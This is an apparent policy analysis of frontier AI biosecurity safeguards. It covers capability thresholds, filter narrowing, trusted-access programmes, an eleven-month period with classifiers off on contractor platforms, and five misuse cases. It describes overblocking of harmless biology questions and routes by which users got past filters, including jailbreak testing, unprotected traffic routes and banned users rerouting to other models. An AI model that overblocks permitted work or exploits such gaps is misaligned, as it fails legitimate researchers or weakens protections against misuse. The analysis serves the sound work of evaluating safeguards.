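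The two thresholds arguably call for different treatment. Labeling a model CB-2 means claiming that it can replace the world's top weapons specialists, which is a much stronger claim than the lower threshold involves. If a company applied the label to every model it couldn't clear, people would soon stop taking the label seriously. The label also matters because Anthropic recommends a broader safety argument and much stronger weight security for models at CB-2. Below CB-2, the wider filter is voluntary, so the company can narrow or remove it without breaking any commitment.

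### Warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2

One proposal is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would correspond to a bottleneck that AI had made easier to get past, and no one would have to show that a model could help with a complete weapon. The triggers would be based on measurements, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. The company would announce the triggers and the matching safeguards before testing. If a model met a trigger, the company would have to justify not acting.

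The proposal doesn't specify the levels. A rough test is to invent some triggers and apply them to the three Mythos models.

| Invented trigger | Mythos 5, June | Mythos 5.1, September | Mythos 5.2, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist teams outscore specialist teams overall | Met | Narrowly missed | Unclear, but experts wrote the best report |
| Graders think the work would take at least 30 days without AI | Met (72.5 days) | No estimate | Missed (15 days) |
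| Most participants say the task was impossible without the model | No figure | Met (7 of 9) | Met (13 of 16 and 14 of 16) |

The oldest model would have met the first two triggers, but its two successors might not have, although nothing suggests that Claude models became worse at biology between June and November. The teams changed, and in November the tasks did too. The third trigger is more consistent, but it relies on people's guesses about what they could have done without a tool they had just used for two days.

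Test scores are not much steadier. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, while its less capable predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that left out small steps that earned marks. A threshold of 0.80 would have triggered safeguards for Mythos Preview but not for the more capable Mythos 5.

These problems can be fixed, though the fixes have drawbacks. A company could keep one task secret, use it for every new model, and include teams that work without AI. It would also need many more than five or six teams. It could borrow the idea of two cut-offs, so that once a model met a trigger, its successors would keep the extra safeguard until several results suggested it wasn't needed. Under that rule, the June result would have put the safeguard on all three models. But if that result had been a fluke, biologists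 would have worked under an unnecessary safeguard for months.

Whether warning levels would bind a company depends on what it must do when a model reaches one. Anthropic already sets marks in advance for several of its biological tests, including the virology tests on which Mythos 5.1 scored well. But Anthropic does not have to adopt any particular safeguard when a model passes a mark, so the marks inform its judgement without limiting it. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are closer to the proposal, because the company has committed to drawing up a plan when a model reaches one.

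Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 5, released between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, suggests how a real trigger could help. Anthropic gave Opus 5 only the ordinary ASL-3 protections, on the grounds that it posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Taken literally, that reasoning supports giving Opus 5 the same safeguards as Mythos 5, which were broader. The two models scored close together on the automated tests aimed at CB-2, and Opus 5 did better on some measures. Anthropic considers Opus 5 the weaker model overall and may have had good evidence for that. But because Anthropic announced no trigger in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard to both models.

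A warning level would probably help most with weight security. A company can revise a filter within weeks, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's, but much better protection against state hackers takes far longer to build. If the company waits for a confirmed CB-2 model before starting, it will have the model before the security is ready. A sensible first level might therefore require the company to apply a wide biology filter before public release and to start work on stronger security, with a deadline.

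More levels would also create more thresholds to dispute. A company could say that a model fell just short of a warning level, much as it now says that a model fell just short of CB-2. Each dispute would matter less, because each level would add only one or two safeguards. A harder problem is that the company would still choose the tasks, recruit the teams, run the tests and interpret the results. It could also rewrite the levels, since the arrangement would be voluntary.

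### What outsiders made of the Mythos 5.1 decision

An outside review of the published evidence agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but criticized how the company had reached that conclusion.

The judgement depended heavily on a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the exercises, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of them thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero out of four. With a panel that small, replacing one person could change the apparent result. The reviewers wanted more experts. They also wanted new automated tests for CB-2, because they knew of none that Anthropic had introduced since May. Human exercises take a long time to organise, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1.

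The reviewers also suspected that Mythos 5.1 could have done better on one automated test, the sequence design task. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer time and a text allowance worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people's resources cost two to ten times as much as the model's. The model still matched top human performers, so a larger allowance might have put it clearly ahead.

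Anthropic ran a second version of that task with twice the text allowance, 24 hours of computer time and a set of earlier attempts to learn from. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, whereas earlier models had improved on all but one. This supports the reviewers' suspicion that the standard test understated the model's ability. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra text and computer time, because the model also had the earlier attempts. Running the task with several different amounts of text and computer time, and nothing else changed, would show this fairly cheaply.

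The most serious complaint was the lack of an independent verdict. METR tested Mythos 5.1 for its ability to automate AI research, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own. On biology, outsiders designed some of the tests and graded some of the results, but Anthropic published no outside organisation's view on whether the model had crossed CB-2. That is a large omission because the decision rests on judgement and the company making it wants to release the model. The reviewers wanted, at a minimum, a third party to see all the unpublished evidence, question Anthropic and publish its own conclusion.

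Such a check need not delay a release for long. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days. A verdict on CB-2 would take more work, since an outside assessor would have to review the human exercises as well as the scores. But most of those exercises end before the company makes its decision, and the assessor could watch them as they happen.

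## Loosening safeguards and opening access to verified researchers

Anthropic's broad filter on Fable 5 guarded against a danger the company could not confirm, and the burden fell mostly on people with harmless questions. A developer can reduce that burden without giving up the protection by making the filter better at separating harmless requests from dangerous ones. It can also set different limits for different users, so that a vaccine company can get answers that an anonymous account can't.

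Better filters mostly help patients, students and doctors, whose questions rarely resemble an attacker's. But professional biologists often ask the same questions an attacker would, so a developer needs to know who they are before it can safely answer.

### How Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's filter

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers against Fable 5's launch filter, which rerouted almost every biology question. Users went on to report harmless requests that set off the filter and sessions that stopped in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. One observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

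The classifier applies a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It should catch clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones. It also catches some requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. At launch, this margin was wide enough to include most ordinary biology.

For the August revision, staff rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses before they retrained the classifier. The rules had to come first because the classifier learns from examples that staff label according to those rules. For example, if a rule treated every mention of a virus as suspect, the classifier would learn to block a parent asking about a child's flu.

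The revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People could then expect Fable 5 itself to explain a lab result, discuss symptoms or help with a biology course, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. The safeguards still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with some harmless questions inside the remaining safety margin.

A filter can fire less often because its rules allow more, because its safety margin is narrower, or because it has become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Only the last of these adds no risk, since the other two let through some requests that the old filter would have stopped, and a few of those may be dangerous. Anthropic's revision appears to have combined all three, and the 85% figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

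Anthropic also did not publish a figure for the dangerous requests that the classifier missed before or after the change. It said only that it had checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. Comparing the two versions would need some care because the rules changed too. If the new rules allow a request that the old ones forbade, answering it is an error only by the old standard. The fairest test would run both classifiers on the same requests, labelled by outside experts who had no part in writing either set of rules.

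Anthropic also narrowed the 85% claim within weeks. In September, its post *Made with Fable 5.1* described the figure as a fall in how often the filter fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be true, since ordinary users probably ask most of the biology questions, but scientists who design molecules may have noticed no change. In the same post, Anthropic reported that two outside organisations had tested its cybersecurity filter but mentioned no equivalent test of the biology filter.

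Anthropic also made blocks less disruptive without changing the classifier, by upgrading the model that answers blocked questions. In June, it reported that Fable 5 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in the areas where its classifiers fired, because Opus 4.8 was answering. By August, blocked biology questions were going to the newer Opus 5. A better fallback model helps both users blocked by mistake and users blocked for good reason, so a developer can keep upgrading it only while it remains well short of dangerous.

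### What a missed request would have to cost

A hypothetical example shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A broad filter blocks 90% of the harmless requests and 99% of the dangerous ones. A narrower filter blocks 13.5% of the harmless requests, 85% fewer than the broad filter, and 97% of the dangerous ones. Only the 85% figure comes from Anthropic.

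| | Broad filter | Narrower filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | About 900,000 | About 135,000 |
| Dangerous requests blocked | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Harmless requests blocked for each dangerous one | About 91,000 | About 14,000 |

For every million requests, the narrower filter allows about 765,000 more harmless ones than the broad filter and misses 0.2 more dangerous ones, or one in every five million requests. The broad filter is therefore worth keeping only if missing a dangerous request does more than about 3.8 million times as much harm as blocking a harmless one (765,000 divided by 0.2).

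The broad filter could still be worth keeping, because a miss could be extremely expensive. If a wrongful block wastes $1 of someone's time on average, the average miss would have to cost more than $3.8 million to justify the broad filter. An epidemic that killed 10,000 people would cost $87.5 billion at the US government's value per life, so the broad filter would be justified if more than about one missed request in 23,000 led to such an epidemic. Most misses would cause no harm, because the user would already know the answer, fail in the laboratory or give up, but nobody knows whether the true rate is above or below one in 23,000.

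The result also depends heavily on numbers that a developer can't measure well. If 1,000 of the million requests were dangerous, rather than 10, the break-even ratio would fall from 3.8 million to about 38,000. If the narrower filter also caught only 90% of the dangerous requests, the ratio would fall further, to about 8,500.

| Dangerous requests per million | Share the narrower filter catches | Break-even ratio |
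|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 3.8 million |
| 10 | 90% | 850,000 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 8,500 |

Anthropic published the fall in fallbacks but not a miss rate, so it gave outsiders only one side of this calculation. The miss rate takes more work to measure. In a test with 100 dangerous requests, the broad filter would miss about one and the narrower filter about three, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. A developer would need several hundred dangerous test requests for each filter to distinguish a 99% catch rate from a 97% one with reasonable confidence.

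Assigning the same $1 cost to every wrongful block ignores the difference between a homework question and a stalled drug project. The narrower filter lets nearly all the homework questions through, but many of the 135,000 harmless requests it still blocks likely come from people doing serious biology, and each of those blocks probably costs far more than $1.

### Checking the person as well as the request

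No classifier can distinguish between two people who type the same sentence, but a verified employer, a stated research project and a history of ordinary use all make a harmless explanation more likely.

Extending the invented example shows how good the vetting has to be. Suppose genuine researchers sent 100,000 of the 135,000 harmless requests the narrower filter still blocks. The company sets up a vetted route that admits 80% of these researchers and, by mistake, 5% of the people behind the dangerous requests. The route lets through 80,000 more harmless requests and about 0.5 more dangerous ones, a ratio of 165,000 to one.

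That is a much worse ratio than the narrower filter's 3.8 million to one. To be as worthwhile, the vetted route would have to free requests worth about 23 times as much on average. That seems plausible for drug development, where a useful answer could save days of laboratory work. Alternatively, the company could make its vetting much stricter and admit only about 0.2% of the attackers.

A company can also keep blocking the worst requests and monitor vetted accounts, which limits what an impostor can gain. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some limits on the scientists they approve. These limits are needed because a verified job does not prove good intent, and the users in Anthropic's five misuse cases were working scientists.

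### Who gets in

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser limits on biology but keeps the company's other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed the Mythos part of the programme with the US government and has opened it slowly. *Expanding support for scientists*, from late August, announced up to $50,000 in credits for a research project. By then Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in the Mythos programme, but biologists and chemists could still use only its Opus-class models for their professional work.

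When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only certain US organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the government to give more partners access, including foreign ones. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

Approval doesn't guarantee continuous access. Mythos 5 became unavailable, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government lifted export controls on the model. A laboratory that relied on the model would have had to stop work or switch models, even if it had followed the rules. Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety, which may deter companies with secret compounds. It is introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's infrastructure instead.

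OpenAI has several overlapping access schemes. One of them, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, serves selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Their staff get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and other acute risks.

A separate scheme opens OpenAI's mainline models to vetted organisations for work such as developing vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove who they are, show that they are authorised to act for their organisation and describe research that fits its mission. The terms also call for channels for reporting misconduct, controls against rogue insiders, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and OpenAI can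 suspend access without a refund.

These terms make the customer responsible for part of the monitoring. A university can see things that OpenAI can't, such as whether a postdoc's questions relate to their project. It also risks losing its contract and its reputation. But this works only if the customer takes the duty seriously, and a completed checklist is weak evidence that it does.

For more advanced work, OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. OpenAI announced it as a research preview in April (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026) and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, it comes in two tiers. The Discovery tier uses an older model and covers everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research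 tier includes the newest model, covers frontier biology and requires a further review.

OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Discovery users have the weaker model. This is probably because it has vetted them less thoroughly. Vetting and monitoring can partly substitute for each other, so a developer could give more people access by monitoring them more closely.

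OpenAI has also made special arrangements for people who work on defence against outbreaks. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), it promised access for government scientists, national laboratories, academic groups, companies and nonprofits with suitable expertise, but kept the right to narrow or revoke it. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind through its API. Approved uses still exclude dangerous gain-of-function research (broadly, work that could make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading).

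| Programme | Who can apply | What opens | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals; for Mythos 5.1 in September, only US organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology limits | Help that Anthropic's other safeguards block |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | Mainline models for approved biology work | Uses outside the approved application |
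| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with business agreements; laboratories at US universities | Specialised models, in two tiers | Products for customers and use by outsiders |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Researchers, public-health teams and mission-driven organisations | Free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive work | Dangerous gain-of-function research |

Nearly all of these routes require access through an institution, which excludes independent researchers and students without a sponsoring laboratory. Small organisations may struggle to appoint someone to watch for insider threats. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only US universities, so a virologist at a public university in Kenya would need the university to have an Enterprise or Business agreement. Even at an approved university, one laboratory's access doesn't cover other laboratories. OpenAI also forbids using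 GPT-Rosalind in customer-facing products, so a start-up can't build it into a research tool for other scientists.

Some of these exclusions make sense, because an institution can supervise its staff, and a company that resold access would bring in users OpenAI had never checked. The rule about US universities is harder to defend on safety grounds, since a laboratory's country is a poor guide to how careful it is. OpenAI may find it easier to verify American institutions first. Researchers who can't get access may turn to open-weight models, some of which answered the clinical-sample question that Claude Opus 5.5 refused.

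A better scheme would give excluded scientists a way to earn trust. For instance, a biosafety committee at another institution could vouch for an independent researcher, or a developer could start newcomers on a closely monitored tier and move them up after months of ordinary use. OpenAI's two tiers already come close to this, though approval for Discovery does not guarantee promotion to Research.

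### What refusals cost researchers

Most published evidence about the burden on legitimate scientists consists of refusal counts. In SecureBio's tracking, for example, one Anthropic model left more than four in ten harmless biology prompts unanswered even after it improved in early November. OpenAI has conceded that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, but it gave no number.

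Benchmarks offer another measure of how much safeguards hinder research, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific tasks done on a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. But the gap is only 0.7 percentage points, and in September Anthropic put the standard error for each model on this test at 3.5 to 4.5 points. Most of the tasks presumably never trigger a biology filter, so the average would stay high even if the safeguards greatly hindered the few biologists affected.

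A biologist blocked from using the stronger model loses whatever it can do that the fallback model can't. Protein design gives some idea of how large that loss could be. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and asked it to design proteins that would bind to each of 12 targets, a common early step in making a drug. Outside laboratories tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. At those rates, a team would have to test about 20 designs from Mythos 5.1 to get ten that work, compared with 67 to 100 in a typical project.

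This comparison probably overstates the harm from a block, because a blocked scientist can still use an Opus model. On a separate protein design test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards, about midway between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. A verified researcher with a less restricted Opus 5.5 might therefore lose little by not having Mythos. It is unclear how much an unverified researcher would lose, because Anthropic did not report Opus 5.5's score on that test with its ordinary safeguards on.

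Faster design would also speed up only part of the path to a new drug. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August, describes such tasks as typical of some early stages of drug development and notes that many delays have more to do with policy and operations than with science. So a filter that doubled design time would not double the time needed to bring a drug to patients.

None of these numbers measures the research that scientists delayed or abandoned because of a refusal. A company could estimate this when its access programme has more qualified applicants than places. It could choose among them by lottery, then compare how many experiments were completed or drug candidates confirmed after six months by those admitted and those still waiting. This would replace some of the guesswork about *C*, the cost of a safeguard, with data, and no one would have to handle anything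 dangerous.

### The recombinant DNA precedent

Biologists have loosened safeguards on their own field before. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying foreign genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss how the work could resume safely.

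In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of physical containment, according to the suspected danger. For some riskier work, scientists also had to use bacteria too weak to survive well outside the laboratory. Like Fable 5's first filter, the guidelines were deliberately cautious because nobody knew how large the danger was.

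Later evidence was mostly reassuring. At a workshop in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists also tested one of the feared outcomes directly in a high-containment laboratory, and found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. Some biologists disputed how widely that result applied. Meanwhile, laboratories ran more and more recombinant DNA experiments without any known outbreak.

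In December 1978, NIH exempted several classes of experiment from its rules, lowered the containment required for many others, and gave more responsibility to biosafety committees at universities and other institutions. It relaxed the rules again in 1980 and 1982 but never abolished them. NIH began with the work that looked least dangerous and relied on local supervision as it reduced central control. Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying something similar by narrowing their filters and giving vetted institutions more access.

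The early rules also delayed legitimate research, a problem that a blocked user of Fable 5 would recognize. In 1978, a Harvard team flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to work on the human insulin gene under the containment that the rules required, but contamination spoiled the attempt. Genentech, a young biotechnology company, had already made human insulin in bacteria. The rules gave it an advantage because it used synthetic DNA, which avoided the restrictions on the natural gene.

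The comparison is weakest on the kind of danger involved. The 1976 guidelines mainly addressed accidents by scientists who wanted to avoid them, whereas biosecurity filters also have to stop people who want to cause harm and will adapt to get around them. NIH could also test a feared accident safely in a sealed laboratory, but nobody can ethically test whether a model would help someone carry out an attack.

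An uneventful record is also much less informative about attacks than about accidents. If one recombinant DNA experiment in 1,000 had caused an infection, the chance of completing 5,000 experiments without an infection would have been under 1%. Attacks are so rare that years without one prove little. On Righetti's central estimates, the chance of ten years without a deliberate epidemic would be 98.5% at the baseline risk and 90% if AI had passed his two tests and had no safeguards. Ten such years should therefore reduce a developer's odds that AI had raised the risk to that level by only about 9%.

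AI models also change too quickly to build up such a record. Laboratory bacteria were essentially the same in 1980 as in 1976, so evidence about their safety accumulated. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 the month after it narrowed the filter, and replaced that with Fable 5.2 in November. A filter that was narrow enough for biologists and safe enough for Fable 5 might be too loose for a successor that could give a more capable answer to the same question.

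## Checking whether safeguards still work after release

A filter can become inadequate even if the model behind it never changes. Someone may find a way past it, or it may not run on all the traffic its developer thinks it covers. The model may also reach people the developer didn't plan for, such as professional scientists using a service whose filter was built to stop novices. The model's capability evaluations would give the same results in all these cases, but the residual risk would be higher.

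In *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, distinguishes four things evaluators may be testing: a model, a system as someone has set it up, a set of safeguards, or how well people perform with AI. If a filter does well in a developer's test environment, that is evidence about the filter, but it doesn't show that the filter is switched on in every product.

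### What developers can measure

Coverage is the share of traffic that a safeguard runs on. If a filter has coverage *c* and blocks a share *d* of the dangerous requests it checks, it stops *c* × *d* of all dangerous requests. For example, a filter that runs on 99% of traffic and blocks 97% of the dangerous requests it checks stops about 96% overall.

That calculation assumes that dangerous requests are as common on the unprotected routes as anywhere else. They may be more common there, because attackers look for weak points. If half of all dangerous requests went through the unprotected 1%, the same filter would stop fewer than 49% of them. A developer needs separate results for each product and access tier, because an average weighted by traffic would barely change if a small route had no filter.

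False positives are fairly easy to estimate because the developer has a record of every block, and experts can label a sample to see how many were mistakes. The rate can change without any announcement, as SecureBio's tracking showed, so it needs regular checking. False negatives are much harder to count because a dangerous request that gets through looks like ordinary traffic. Developers mostly estimate them by sending test attacks.

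Developers measure the effort needed to defeat a filter by paying specialists to attack it and recording how long they take to get past it. They also need to know how many kinds of question a successful attack works on, and how capable the model still is afterwards. An attack that gets past the filter is less of a threat if it leaves the model giving muddled answers.

Finding no successful attack is only modestly reassuring. Suppose testers work for 1,000 hours without success. If successes come at random, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 330 hours, at 95% confidence. Attackers around the world could easily spend that many hours combined.

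The choice of testers matters too. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz was struck that the UK's AISI seemed much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks. A developer that relied only on its own staff and bug bounties might therefore overestimate its filter's strength.

Response time should include the time a developer takes to notice a fault as well as the time it takes to fix it. If noticing the fault takes a month and fixing it takes an hour, the fault lasts for about a month.

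### Eleven months without a filter

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a serious gap in its safeguards. AI companies pay contractors to converse with their models and rate the answers, then use this feedback in training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap began when the company first released a model with ASL-3 protections. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

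The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the records through which suspicious conversations would have reached a reviewer, which were two of Anthropic's several layers of protection.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that CB-1 covers. If one person in a million wanted to make a biological weapon, a random group of 50,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including one. But attackers can choose where to apply for work, and Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

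Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz explains how Anthropic discovered the gap. An outside tip exposed a separate problem on the same platforms in April, when a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had been open for several weeks. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

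Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed during the eleven months of unfiltered access, to check for misuse. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

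Large-scale misuse is unlikely given the review, but staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. This is a weakness because an attacker hired as a red-teamer could have passed off dangerous questions as part of the job. If 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with scanning 133 million exchanges.

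Sonnet 5 may also have missed some dangerous conversations. It flagged hundreds of red-teaming transcripts, so it could detect harmful content, but that doesn't show what share it caught. Anthropic could estimate that share by mixing in transcripts known to be harmful and counting how many the model flags.

Large searches can also fail in simpler ways. When Anthropic investigated a different problem, incidents during cybersecurity tests, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three. It later realised it had left out some relevant transcripts, and found a fourth incident among them.

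In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", without considering the human feedback platforms. In August, after the discovery, it revised the February rating up to "low". Although the models were no more capable than Anthropic had thought in February, their safeguards were weaker.

Anthropic was right to raise the rating even though it found no clear misuse. A company that has overlooked one large gap for eleven months has probably overlooked others, as Anthropic itself said. The size of the increase is harder to judge. Mowshowitz complained that the company has no strict definition of "very low" or "low", so the estimated risk could have risen by half or tenfold.

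Outsiders have done little to check the biological part of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered a different section for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review when the report came out.

### Five biology cases from 2026

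The contractor gap concerned people who might have misused a model. The following month, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its models for research that could support biological weapons development. It withheld the scientists' names, countries and institutions.

| Who | Kind of concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military ties | A grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, at a military institute | The filter blocked the requests; Anthropic banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies |
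| A researcher outside the US | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models; Anthropic banned the user |
| A customer of a reseller | A grant application about how the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, unblocked; Anthropic banned the account |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Venom-based molecules meant as medicines, using methods that could also produce paralysing agents | The filter mostly did not intervene; Anthropic banned the account |
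| A researcher in a national programme | Redesign of several toxins, with progress reports that kept some of their identities vague | The filter mostly did not intervene; Anthropic banned the researcher |

Anthropic did not claim that these scientists meant harm, but some news coverage went further. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) refers to research that "could have led to biological weapons", which is closer to the evidence.

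The users' secrecy is weak evidence of bad intent. They disguised their locations because Anthropic doesn't offer its service where they worked, and a scientist there who wanted help with a cancer drug would have had to do the same. The progress reports are more suspicious because the researcher asked Claude to keep them vague, but people also omit details to protect unpublished or commercially valuable work.

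Even honest researchers may be wrong about what their research is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If they had used an AI model, a developer reading their conversations would have found no sign of a plan to hurt anyone. The institution behind a project may therefore be better evidence of its purpose than what its staff type, and the military institute was one of Anthropic's reasons for investigating the first case.

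The cases aren't a representative sample either, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. In 30 days, it counted about 35 research efforts linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

The cases are better evidence about the safeguards. The filters worked as Anthropic intended in the mosquito-borne virus and bird flu cases. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic judged that these weaker models had given mostly clerical help. The filter did not stop the research, but it probably kept the researcher from getting much better help.

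The filter blocked little of the toxin and venom projects because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were professionals working on new molecules. The smallpox-family application also got through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. That user was working with Opus 5, and Fable 5's wider filter would probably have blocked much of the work.

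Banning accounts had limited effect. The operator of the platform in the first case returned within days, and later routed the service's biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. A count of banned accounts would have made Anthropic's response look more successful than it was. A better measure would be how long a banned user stays away, though a company can only count the returns it detects.

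Anthropic concluded that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. It also wants to keep enough data to spot misuse, because no one can review conversations that weren't stored. The cases support both points, though at least one of the users was affiliated with a credible institution and might have passed the vetting.

### GovAI's proposed standard

Anthropic's disclosures are unusually detailed, but they don't allow anyone to compare its safeguards with another company's. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* is an attempt to make that possible. It has seven recommendations for developers:

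1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the false-positive rate on harmless requests.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Judge whether safeguards are adequate for each major way of offering a model, instead of once per model.
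4. Specify how safeguards must strengthen as uplift increases within a capability tier.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever trusted access relaxes a model's restrictions.

The fourth recommendation would change current practice the most. Anthropic's plan for CB-1 sets the same minimum protection for Claude Opus 4 and its far more capable successors, and Fable 5's wider filter was voluntary.

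A fixed minimum becomes inadequate as models become capable of more harm. Residual harm is roughly the harm expected without safeguards multiplied by the share of dangerous requests that get through. If a filter checks 99% of dangerous requests and blocks 97% of those, about 4% get through. If a later model in the same tier could do four times as much harm, that share would have to fall to about 1% to keep residual harm the same. Even a perfect filter would miss the 1% of requests it doesn't check, so the developer would have to find and close the unprotected routes as well as improve the filter.

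Under the fifth recommendation, a discovery such as the contractor gap should lead a company to reconsider whether its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic did this when it corrected its February rating. But it closed the gap in April and didn't publish the correction until August, in its next periodic report. Customers and governments relied on an assessment that was no longer accurate for those four months. A standard could set a deadline for correcting a published rating, which would be more useful than a general duty to reassess.

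The third recommendation might not have exposed the contractor gap, because a company can report only on the access routes it knows about, and Anthropic hadn't recognised its human feedback platforms as a source of risk. The standard would work better if it also required a complete list of the ways that anyone, including staff, contractors and testers, can reach a model.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine results for filters, access controls, monitoring and other protections into one grade. The grade would indicate whether a service's safeguards are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. The safeguards might stop a novice working alone, for example, but not a well-funded team. This would give developers a measure they currently lack and could match against a capability threshold.

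If evaluators average the results, excellent monitoring could make up for a filter that isn't running, which makes little sense if the monitoring depends on the filter's records. A safer rule would cap the grade at the level of the weakest protection an attacker must get past. But that could be too harsh when two protections are independent, because a mediocre filter backed by good monitoring can be better than either alone. Evaluators would have to test the protections together, but GovAI acknowledges that most current evaluations cover only the safeguards on the model itself.

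### What stands in the way

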